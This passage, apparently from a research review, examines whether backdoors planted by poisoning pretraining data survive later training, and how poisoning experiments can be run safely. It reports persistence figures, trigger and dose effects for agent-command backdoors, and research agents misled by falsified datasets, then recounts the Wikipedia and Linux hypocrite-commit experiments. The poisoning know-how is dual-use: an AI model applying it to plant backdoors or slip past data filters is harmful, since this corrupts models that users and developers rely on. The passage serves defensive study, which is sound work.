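The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often use many more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter and almost 60 times as much text as the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on. Nobody has published a test of 250 poisoned documents under such conditions.

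Graf and colleagues have already relied on the figure of 250 to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to comment on. But 250 of their 37-word comments would add only about 12,000 poisoned tokens, roughly 3% of the 420,000 in the original experiment.

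## Does a planted effect survive the later stages of training?

Souly and colleagues tested their 72 models with no training beyond pretraining, but hardly anyone uses a model in that state. Developers usually train it further in up to three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers to the same request and becomes more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Even clean data in these stages can change how often a planted behaviour appears.

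### Why an early measurement can mislead

A success rate measured right after poisoning can overstate how much of the effect will survive later training. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean data, and the models slowly became less likely to switch from English to German. Three ways of mixing the poison into the data had all produced success rates near 100%, but these fell at different speeds. One rate fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps.

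The researchers also imitated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on the Pythia model. This test favoured the defender, because the new examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't deliberately choose such examples, though ordinary safety training may happen to include them.

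An early measurement can also be too low. A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may continue a harmful request with harmful text even if nobody has poisoned it. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor for harmful requests is measurable only after the model has learned to refuse them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a planted command appeared on 2.9% of prompts after pretraining and on 55.9% after clean instruction tuning. The first figure was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent answers.

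### The first test: three of four behaviours survived

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to track the effects of poisoned pretraining data through instruction and preference training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of this data to plant only one of four behaviours in each model, and used clean data for all later training.

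| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted choice |

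The researchers counted a planted behaviour as persistent if they could measure any difference from an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar. For products and facts, they measured which of two prepared answers the model gave a higher probability. Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game showed how much larger an effect can look in a direct comparison like this than in what a model does.

The attack largely failed with harmful requests, but it still had some effect, since the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, because the models had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. In earlier "sleeper agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training didn't remove such backdoors, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models after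 pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the dose of the gibberish poison in tenfold steps. At 0.01% the results resembled those at 0.1% for every model size, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They seem to have trained only one model for each combination of poisoning setting, model size and training stage, since the 105 models they planned to release match the number of combinations (7 × 5 × 3). A second random seed might therefore have changed the borderline results.

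*Train Once, Answer All* later reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a separate training run. This is independent evidence that pretraining can plant these backdoors, but the researchers tested the models after pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the backdoors survive later training.

### The fullest test: from web text to a working agent

The experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* went further by including reinforcement learning and by making the planted behaviour an action. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command chosen by the attacker whenever the trigger appeared.

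The team compared a trigger made of a kind of ordinary text that a user's own request might contain with a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. They tested each model on about 1,000 new prompts, with 32 attempts at each, and searched the answers for the planted command. The table gives the share of prompts on which the command appeared at least once (Pass@32) and, in the last column, the share of individual attempts that contained it. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

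| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning (range) | Single attempts, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
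| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Preference training changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered most of the figures only slightly. The single-attempt figures better reflect what one user would experience. On a single attempt, the largest model wrote the planted command about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger and less than 2% of the time with the rare string.

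The successes with the rare string were also concentrated on certain prompts. In the 4-billion-parameter run where this trigger worked best, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did. On those prompts, about one attempt in five succeeded.

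The control runs leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. The researchers put one clean model of each size through the same later training, and none wrote the command, with or without a trigger. After that training, the poisoned models never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests. On requests that closely resembled the rare-string tests but lacked the trigger, at most 0.06% of their answers contained it. With 32 attempts per prompt, up to 1.0% of these prompts produced the command at least once, so the smallest model's 2.1% with the rare string is weak evidence of a working backdoor.

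Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

The wording of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. The table shows results for the more effective of two styles. With the other style, the largest model's Pass@32 at the end of training was 3.2% for the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% for the rare string. Researchers who tried only that style might have concluded that later training nearly removes such backdoors, so a negative result with one kind of poison is poor evidence that another kind would fail.

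### What does later training remove?

Later training seems to remove a planted behaviour most effectively when it contradicts that behaviour. Of the backdoors Zhang and colleagues planted, only the one for harmful requests failed to survive safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such requests. Training that taught the opposite removed the German answers. Later training probably contained nothing that contradicted producing gibberish after a rare trigger.

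The same explanation may account for an apparent conflict between findings on preference training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. The poisoned examples were about refusals, and the clean preference data was about harmlessness. In the agent experiments, the preference data was also about safe answers, but the backdoor concerned computer commands, and preference training left it almost unchanged.

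Direct contradiction can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in finished models and then trained the models further as software-engineering agents. Clean instruction tuning cut the backdoors' success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, even though the clean examples didn't mention the trigger. Reinforcement learning then left the rate about the same.

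Instruction tuning weakened the backdoor in one study and appeared to strengthen it in the other, probably because the models had different abilities when measurement began. Zhan and colleagues' models could already act on the trigger before the clean training, so their success rate could only fall. The models in *Agentic Backdoors* first had to learn how to answer as an agent. Their success rates after instruction tuning combine the gain from learning this with any loss of the planted behaviour, and the experiment can't separate the two.

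The evidence on model size is mixed. In the agent experiments, attack success rose with model size, but the planted preference studied by Graf and colleagues faded more in larger models. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect. Graf's models were mostly smaller than the agents, and the preference had no trigger. In the main comparison of the agent experiments, every model trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. The larger models may have kept the backdoor better because of their size, or because they had less training relative to their size.

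### Why 250 documents were enough for gibberish but not for a command

The planted command became much rarer at lower doses. The researchers tested this with the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, using a single seed:

| Share of training data | Poisoned documents | Pass@32, at the end | Single attempts, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
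| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The fall may be less steep than it looks, because the seed gave the highest of the three results at 0.1%. From the average of 10.5%, the drop to 0.8% is still large. The results for the two lowest doses are in the wrong order, which the researchers attribute to chance. The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The command never appeared in answers to the same tasks without the trigger, so this model did respond to the trigger, but another run at the same dose might not.

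The five runs with 250 poisoned documents left no trace of the command, although that number was enough to produce gibberish. One reason is that the documents in the agent experiments were shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. A fairer comparison by volume would use 2,500 of the shorter documents, or about 500,000 tokens.

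Volume can't explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 0.01% gibberish poison, and the behaviour survived almost as well as at ten times the dose. In the agent study, which used the same model size, amount of training text and dose, the planted command appeared on 0.8% of prompts. The two teams used different later training, but the main reason is probably that they planted different behaviours. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce one particular command in the middle of an unrelated task.

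The agent results therefore limit how far the figure of 250 documents applies, but they do not refute the rule that the number needed stays nearly constant as datasets grow. That number could be 250 for gibberish and many thousands for a command.

The agent runs are too few to test this. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 at the end of training was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest, though the amount of clean text also differed. The middle size's 20.8% is more than twice its best result with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Either the extra clean text in that comparison mattered greatly, or chance differences between runs can outweigh a tenfold change in the number of poisoned documents.

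### Poison that skipped the filters

The agent experiments are the closest published approximation to the last two steps of a real attack, in which poison changes a model and the change lasts. They skip the first two steps, in which a crawler collects the poison and filters fail to remove it, because the researchers added their documents to FineWeb, a web collection that its makers had already filtered.

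At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comment sections, an attacker using only that route would have to post on about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data, and on about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500. The 500,000-document attack, which worked 92.7% of the time, therefore depends on access that nobody has shown an outsider could get. The 2,500-document attack is easier to imagine, but it had a far weaker effect.

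The results with the rare string suggest that a filter could work without catching nearly all the poison, though the researchers argue that it would need to because small amounts are enough. A filter that removed nine tenths of the poison would cut a dose of 0.1% to roughly 0.01%, at which the command almost disappeared. Every poisoned document also paired the trigger with the same command, so a developer who looked for repeated strings might find many of the documents at once. The ordinary-text trigger could be harder to defend against. For the largest model, the researchers tested it at 0.1% and at 250 documents, a 2,000-fold difference in dose, and nobody knows where between those doses the effect fades.

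Several other simplifications could change the result in either direction. The later training was probably much lighter than a large company's. For the largest model, preference training took 25 minutes and reinforcement learning used 200 tasks. More clean training might remove more of the backdoor, although the stages the researchers ran after instruction tuning removed little of it. They also left out mid-training, when many developers give extra weight to selected data. Mid-training could dilute the poison, or repeat it if some of the selected data is poisoned.

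The researchers counted a success when the command appeared in the text of an answer, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the command would do damage. A language model checked samples of these answers and classified 98.5% of the commands with the ordinary-text trigger, and 93.7% with the rare string, as working as written. A deployed agent may still need a user's permission to run such a command, or may run it in a closed environment where it can do little harm.

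The largest agent has 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size without levelling off, but three sizes are limited evidence about models that much larger. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check whether the backdoors survive. For *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless poison while pretraining French-English models with up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They released the models, hundreds of intermediate checkpoints and instruction-tuned versions of some models, so other researchers can study how long the effects last without paying for the pretraining.

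## Can a realistic test be kept harmless?

An experiment on a private copy of a dataset exposes nobody to the poison, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pick up the poisoned material or what the material would do in a developer's full training run. Researchers have found three ways to get closer to a real attack without exposing the public to harm. They can hide the false material from everyone except the system they are testing (containment), work with a developer who agrees to train on it (consent), or plant something that would do no damage if it spread (harmless content).

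### Containment: false datasets that only the agents could find

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tests AI research agents, which search for data, analyse it and write up the findings. In its scenario, an attacker copies a public dataset, falsifies it and uploads the new version, which an honest scientist's agent then finds and uses. The agent fetches the false data while working, and no model trains on it, so the study is more useful as an example of containment than as evidence of how poisoned training data changes a model.

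For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination, European fertility rates and the safety of self-driving cars, the researchers made two falsified versions of real data that supported opposite conclusions. They put one version at a time in a private repository on a site for sharing data or code, where ordinary visitors couldn't see it. The agents searched these sites through a program the researchers had written, which logged in with the researchers' own key and changed the sites' replies so that private datasets looked public. The researchers checked the agents' logs and found no sign that any agent had noticed.

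They tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. One researcher falsified the data, and another independently wrote three prompts for each topic without naming a dataset in any of them. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs (3 agents × 5 topics × 2 versions × 3 prompts × 5 repeats).

The agent was fully misled in 49.56% of the runs, meaning it reported the false findings without any caveat, and in another 9.78% it reported them with a caveat or some suspicion. Agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of these they attributed it to a mistake rather than malice. All 450 runs included a falsified dataset, so there was no ordinary control run. The two opposite versions partly make up for this because they misled the agents about equally often (58% and 60%, including partial successes), which the agents' existing opinions can't explain.

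In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers told the agents in 150 of them to carry out a provenance audit, a set of five checks such as looking for publications that cite the dataset and comparing it with related data. None of the audited runs ended with a fully misled agent, though 13 were partial successes for the attacker. If the runs were independent, zero in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Agents flagged the false dataset in 77% of the audited runs. The comparison with related data and a search for statistical oddities best predicted whether an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk, so a more careful forger might succeed more often.

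Containment made the test less realistic. The researchers told the agents to try the special search program before the wider web, which may have raised the share of runs in which the agents downloaded the false dataset (84%). Of those runs, 59% ended with a fully misled agent, and this figure depends less on the search program. Keeping the repository private could also have made the attack look weaker than it would be in public, where a real attacker could fake downloads, or stronger, because strangers couldn't report the dataset as false.

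The researchers also opened accounts under pseudonyms, in case the agents recognised their names and trusted the data more. The sites therefore hosted false data from people they couldn't identify, and the researchers don't mention asking for permission in their remarks on ethics. The agents had unrestricted internet access, so containing the false data also depended on the agents not reposting it. The falsified datasets are now available only with a password.

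Containment can also work for the early steps of an attack on training data, as Graf and colleagues' tests on private WordPress sites showed.

### Consent: marked text in a developer's training run

Mapmakers sometimes add a fake street so that they can recognise copies of their map. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on a language model. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter English and French model, and inserted invented text into 7,500 out-of-copyright books in its training data. Each book got its own "trap", repeated up to 1,000 times. The altered books made up less than 0.04% of the model's 3 trillion training tokens.

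Training took 17 days on 240 graphics processors, and few researchers could afford that much computing for an experiment on traps alone. The developers were going to train the model anyway, so the experiment added little to the cost.

To find out whether the model had learned a trap, the researchers compared how surprising the text was to CroissantLLM and to another model, Llama 2. In terms of perplexity,

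score = ln(perplexity for CroissantLLM) ÷ ln(perplexity for Llama 2)

Suppose a trap has a perplexity of 50 for both models before CroissantLLM trains on it, which gives a score of 1. If training lowers CroissantLLM's perplexity to 30, the score falls to 0.87. A low score therefore suggests that the text was in the training data. As a control, the researchers generated other texts in the same way and kept them out of training.

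The table shows how well the scores separated traps from control texts. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen trap is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen control text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Length of trap | 10 repeats | 100 repeats | 1,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
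| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated many times were clearly detectable. The model saw each book twice, so it trained on the most repeated traps 2,000 times, yet the test for them was still far from perfect. Odd text was easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the detection score rose from about 0.65 for the most ordinary wording to 0.8 for the strangest.

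The researchers assigned the traps at random in a real training run, so the differences are good evidence of what the model memorised. They are weaker evidence about an outside attack, because the team put the altered books straight into the training data. A developer who removes repeated passages, as the standard recipe for Dolma 3 does, might also delete most of the traps. A follow-up, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), describes traps designed to survive such cleaning and warns that attackers could use similar techniques to spread misinformation.

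### Two later projects planted backdoors

Godey and colleagues went further than a copyright trap, which isn't meant to change what a model does. They planted two backdoors in their Gaperon models to switch the output from English to French or German. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied the data. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned examples, and the models trained on each example once.

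| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The smallest Gaperon model was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, or more than 1,300 per parameter, compared with about 20 per parameter in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues. So the Gaperon result is good evidence that a simple backdoor can survive very large amounts of clean text. It doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough under those conditions, because each backdoor used about 100 times as many.

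In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), other researchers used the public models to examine which parts of the network are involved in the switch. They made ten fake triggers for each language, similar in form to the real one, to separate the trigger's effect from that of any odd phrase.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a more cautious test. The developers trained Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each and included several kinds of harmless poison in the data. One kind was false facts about Pokémon. Each fact appeared in 50 documents and competed with correct information elsewhere in the data. Another was a set of 50 conversations, each included twice, meant to create a backdoor that makes the model answer in German. The developers used poison only in pretraining so that they could investigate whether its effects survive later training.

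They kept the numbers very low to limit unintended effects. Any developer who wants a useful model has the same reason to use little poisoned data, which makes a failed attack hard to interpret. If 100 conversations had no detectable effect on Apertus, a larger attack might still work, since 100 documents were too few even to make a model produce gibberish.

### Harmless content: a secret with no meaning

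In *Winter Soldier* (2025, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues planted an association that is useless to anyone but the dataset's owner. Their method is meant to show the owner whether a company has trained on the dataset. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both strings of random tokens, and tries to make any model trained on the dataset connect the two.

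Neither string in the secret pair appears in the training data. Every training text pushes the model's parameters in a certain direction. The researchers calculated the direction in which the secret pair would push them and searched for other text with a similar effect. *Winter Soldier* calls this "indirect data poisoning" because the training data doesn't contain the behaviour the model is supposed to learn. *Distributed Denial of Science*, by Gyevnár and colleagues, uses the same term for false data that an agent finds online, which doesn't enter through training.

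A meaningless secret makes the effect unusually easy to measure. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of V tokens and never trained on the dataset, the probability that all n tokens pass is

P = (ℓ / V)ⁿ

A token passes if it is among the 20 most likely in a vocabulary of 49,136, which happens by chance about 0.04% of the time. The probability that all five tokens of a response pass by chance is about 10⁻¹⁷. The researchers can therefore calculate the false alarm rate in advance, without a clean model for comparison, unlike in tests with false medical claims.

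Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens. They tested the largest model with four secrets of five tokens each, and the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

Such a tiny probability is strong evidence that the poison had some effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect was. A token can pass the test even if it is only the twentieth most likely choice, and the model would rarely write such a token. An attacker who wanted the model to say something specific would need a much stronger effect.

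The poison would also be easy to remove, since a standard quality filter rated every poisoned text as low quality. The researchers had added the texts directly to the training data, so the method depends on the developer not filtering. The owner must also know the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested only harmless secrets, but they acknowledge that someone could use the method to plant harmful behaviour.

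### Would harmful content behave the same way?

Pretraining treats harmful and harmless text alike, so a model should learn a false fact about a cartoon character about as easily as one about a medicine, if the two are similar in form and the clean data contradicts them equally often. But harmless stand-ins usually differ from the harmful text they replace in other ways too.

A harmless test could make an attack look easier than it is. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others; producing a computer command, for example, is harder to learn than producing gibberish. Later training may also counteract harmful behaviour in particular, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests largely failed.

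Harmless tests seem more reliable for general patterns than for exact numbers. Souly and colleagues found that attacks depended on the number of poisoned examples in the same way whether the model was meant to produce gibberish, switch to German or comply with harmful requests. Clarke and colleagues repeated their German experiment with a preference for owls, and the preference also increased only when they added clean data and included the trigger name in the poison. Halder and colleagues used gibberish and French translations as poison, and in both cases the models' sensitivity changed during training.

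Most of these comparisons are between two harmless behaviours. Researchers could make them more useful by first planting a harmful behaviour and a harmless one of the same form in small private models. If both needed a similar dose of poisoned data, researchers would have better grounds for using only the harmless one in a large training run.

The choice of stand-in matters too. Godey and colleagues added 130 invented facts to Gaperon's training data, and the *Apertus* data includes documents about 100 fictional events. Ordinary text doesn't contradict an event that nobody else has written about. The false Pokémon facts are probably a better stand-in for medical misinformation, because ordinary text includes correct statements that contradict both.

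### Realism, remaining risk and permission

| | What becomes more realistic | What is still missing | Remaining risk | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The system has to find the false material among genuine material | Reactions from the public and, in the study of research agents, any effect on training | The false material leaks | At least the people who own the closed systems, and arguably the sites that host the material |
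| Consent | The poison goes through a developer's full training run | Collection and filtering, if the developer adds the poison directly, and often a large dose | People who use the finished model are exposed to the planted behaviour | The developer |
| Harmless content | Nothing by itself, but it makes larger tests acceptable | Safety training and filters that target harmful content | Unexpected side effects, or attackers who reuse the method | Whoever runs the system, as in any other test |

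Of the three, consent provides the best evidence about training at full size, but a company can refuse, limit the dose or stop the results from being published. Its consent also doesn't cover the people who later use the model. The developers of Gaperon and Apertus disclosed the planted material in their reports, but someone who uses a chatbot built on one of these models may never read them, so consent works best when the planted material is also harmless.

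Harmless content doesn't remove the need for permission, especially in uncontained experiments on live systems, which other researchers have run.

Combining all three methods could cover every step of an attack. A developer could agree to crawl a research team's private pages along with the public web, filter everything as usual, train a model and look for a harmless marker after post-training. The staff who run the filters would have to work without knowing what the marker looks like. The CroissantLLM, Gaperon and Apertus teams all added their material directly to the training data, so they tested what happens after poison gets in, but not whether it would get in.

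## What happened when researchers put false material into live systems?

Some researchers have put false material where the public could find it, without containment or consent. Three such experiments are well documented: invented facts in Wikipedia, faulty code sent to the developers of Linux, and scientific papers about an eye disease that doesn't exist. These experiments are relevant to an early step of a poisoning attack, getting false material past the people and programs that screen contributions to a shared resource, though none of the researchers set out to poison a model's training data.

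### Invented facts about dead philosophers

In November and December 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus added small false claims to Wikipedia and timed how long they lasted. He reported the results in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008). His published log, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, lists 36 claims, nearly all in biographies of philosophers. One was that Boethius had lost two fingers in a childhood accident. Magnus planned to remove any claim still there after 48 hours.

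In that time, Wikipedia's editors undid 15 of the claims and flagged three as doubtful or unsourced. The other 18 went unchallenged. But the editors didn't find all 15 independently. Someone who spots a bad edit often checks the same contributor's other changes, which Magnus calls an association effect. He tried to avoid it, yet on three occasions a single editor undid three of his claims in a row. After adjusting for this and other factors, *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) reports that 10 of 28 claims, or 36%, were corrected or flagged. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 20% to 55%.

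Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reports a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, counting only the claims that somebody caught. An hour after Magnus inserted each claim, editors had undone just six of the 36, so 83% were still in place. In the passive study of Wikipedia's edit history, Carlini and colleagues found that only about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. This figure is probably lower than the 83% mainly because it covers only edits that somebody undid.

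The two studies are about 14 years apart, and biographies of philosophers aren't typical articles. But the age of the data may matter less than expected, since Magnus repeated his experiment for *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and found "surprisingly similar results".

Two less systematic tests had different outcomes. In 2004 the academic Alex Halavais inserted 13 false claims from one pseudonymous account. As Magnus recounts, a user noticed that the account was making bad changes, and all 13 were gone within three hours. The writer Dan Tynan added a single invented fact to the biography of a technology executive, and it remained for three months, through nearly 200 edits. The contrast suggests that each extra falsehood from the same source makes the others easier to find. The published estimates for Wikipedia and for comment sections do not account for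 this effect.

Magnus kept the harm small by writing only about dead people and making mostly trivial claims. Still, anyone who read the articles during those days could have believed the claims, and because many websites copy Wikipedia's text, copies could have remained elsewhere after he removed a claim from Wikipedia. At least once, a claim also stayed up past the 48-hour limit. The log shows that a claim about David Hume was still there after almost 52 hours.

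The study took up some volunteers' time. After one editor removed a false claim about John Stuart Mill, Magnus waited about an hour and a half and inserted another to see how diligent the editor was. The editor removed it two hours later and sent a final warning. Even so, the study had a friendly reception. Anderson called it "brief, clever, and interesting", and expected a larger study to provoke a harsher reaction from Wikipedia's editors.

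### Faulty patches for the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by sending it to a public mailing list. Maintainers, each responsible for part of the code, review the patch and decide whether to accept it. An accepted patch is called a commit.

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, studied what they called hypocrite commits, small patches that fix a minor problem but introduce a flaw that is hard to see. To test whether such patches could get past the Linux kernel's maintainers, they submitted some that August under two false names, one of them "James Bond". The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later traced what happened to each patch. Lu (2021) quoted the board's full report in his reply.

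| Patch | Was it faulty? | What the maintainers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, although the researchers had meant it to be | Accepted it, then asked for its removal eight months later because of the false name |
| 2 | Yes | Recognised it as a copy of an earlier bad patch and rejected it |
| 3 | Yes | Spotted the error and explained how to correct it, but got no corrected version |
| 4 | Yes | Found it incorrect and suggested a better approach |
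| 5 | An incomplete but sincere fix, sent under the false name by accident | Ignored it, because they already knew that the name was false |

Patch 1 was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. No deliberate flaw entered the kernel, so no user was at risk from the experiment.

After examining the patches, the board concluded that the review process had worked as intended. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference that had accepted the paper, also examined them and was less sure. It noted that the maintainers had turned down the three faulty patches for various reasons, "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves" (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three attempts are too few to settle the matter, because even three rejections for the right reasons would be compatible with an acceptance rate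 of up to about 63%.

#### The ethics decision came after the experiment

The conference accepted the paper in November 2020, and several people objected as soon as the researchers posted its abstract on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists wrote to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*. They could find no sign of an ethics review, and they worried that open-source developers would stop trusting academics. They also believed, wrongly, that the researchers had put exploitable code into the kernel. The developers they had spoken to didn't know about the study and couldn't easily check.

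The conference's chairs then asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the work was not research on human subjects and so was outside its remit, and the conference therefore kept the paper. IEEE S&P later called this a mistake, because researchers should get an ethics decision before they run an experiment. The committee also concluded that the ethics board had received too little detail about what the researchers did.

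#### The ban followed honest patches

In April 2021, another member of the same group sent the kernel developers new patches so poor that the developers suspected a second experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, told the sender that "it is wasting our time", as It's FOSS reported. On 20 April he asked the other maintainers to reject everything from the university until they knew what was going on. According to Lu, the patches came from a separate project and the group had sent them in good faith.

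The ban therefore came eight months after the fake patches and in response to sincere ones. A message from the kernel's side on 29 April still accused the university of bad faith. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out that nobody at the university had deceived anyone in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers owed it an apology too.

The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper on 26 April, before the programme committee could vote on whether to retract it. In an open letter, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they wrote that they would never knowingly introduce vulnerabilities. They accepted that they had hurt the developers by studying them without permission.

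Meanwhile, the developers had to check whether they could trust the group's earlier work. The board reports that they re-examined 435 commits and found 349 to be correct and 39 in need of repair. Other developers had already fixed another 25. The rest were obsolete or older than the research group, except for one that was removed at its author's request. A reader commenting on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the Linux news site LWN, counted 85 developers in the report's acknowledgements. Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports that Kroah-Hartman sent in the last corrections about a month after the ban.

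#### A better answer was already in the public record

The clean-up produced better evidence on the researchers' question than the experiment did. More than 60 of the re-examined commits contained errors that had passed the maintainers' review. These were honest mistakes, and deliberate flaws might be easier or harder to spot. But the sample is about 20 times as large as the experiment's three fake patches, and anyone could have examined these public commits without deceiving maintainers.

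The IEEE S&P committee suggested another alternative, a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it thought would have had at least as much scientific value with much less potential for harm.

People disagreed about whether the harm was serious. One commenter on LWN compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click on them, and objected to people citing codes written for medical experiments. Another replied that a senior manager approves such emails and that employees have usually accepted the terms. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter to the conference, argued that wasting someone's time without their consent is already a harm and that deceiving them makes it worse. The maintainers seem to have minded the lost time most with patch 3, because the reviewer had taken the sender for a beginner and tried to teach them. The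 board found it "especially hurtful" that a university was behind it.

This experiment involved code that people review by hand, so it isn't evidence about how training data changes a language model. It matters for research on data poisoning because many public datasets also rely on a few people to check contributions from strangers, and most contributions get through because the checkers assume good faith. If a research group planted false records in such a dataset, its maintainers would have to doubt everything else the group had contributed, just as the kernel developers did.

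The affair is also unusually well documented, because the developers, the conference and the researchers all published accounts of it. Five years later, *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of the incidents behind security researchers' growing interest in research ethics.

### A disease that doesn't exist

Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two fake preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. She made the joke easy to spot. According to Futurism, the papers refer to *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*.

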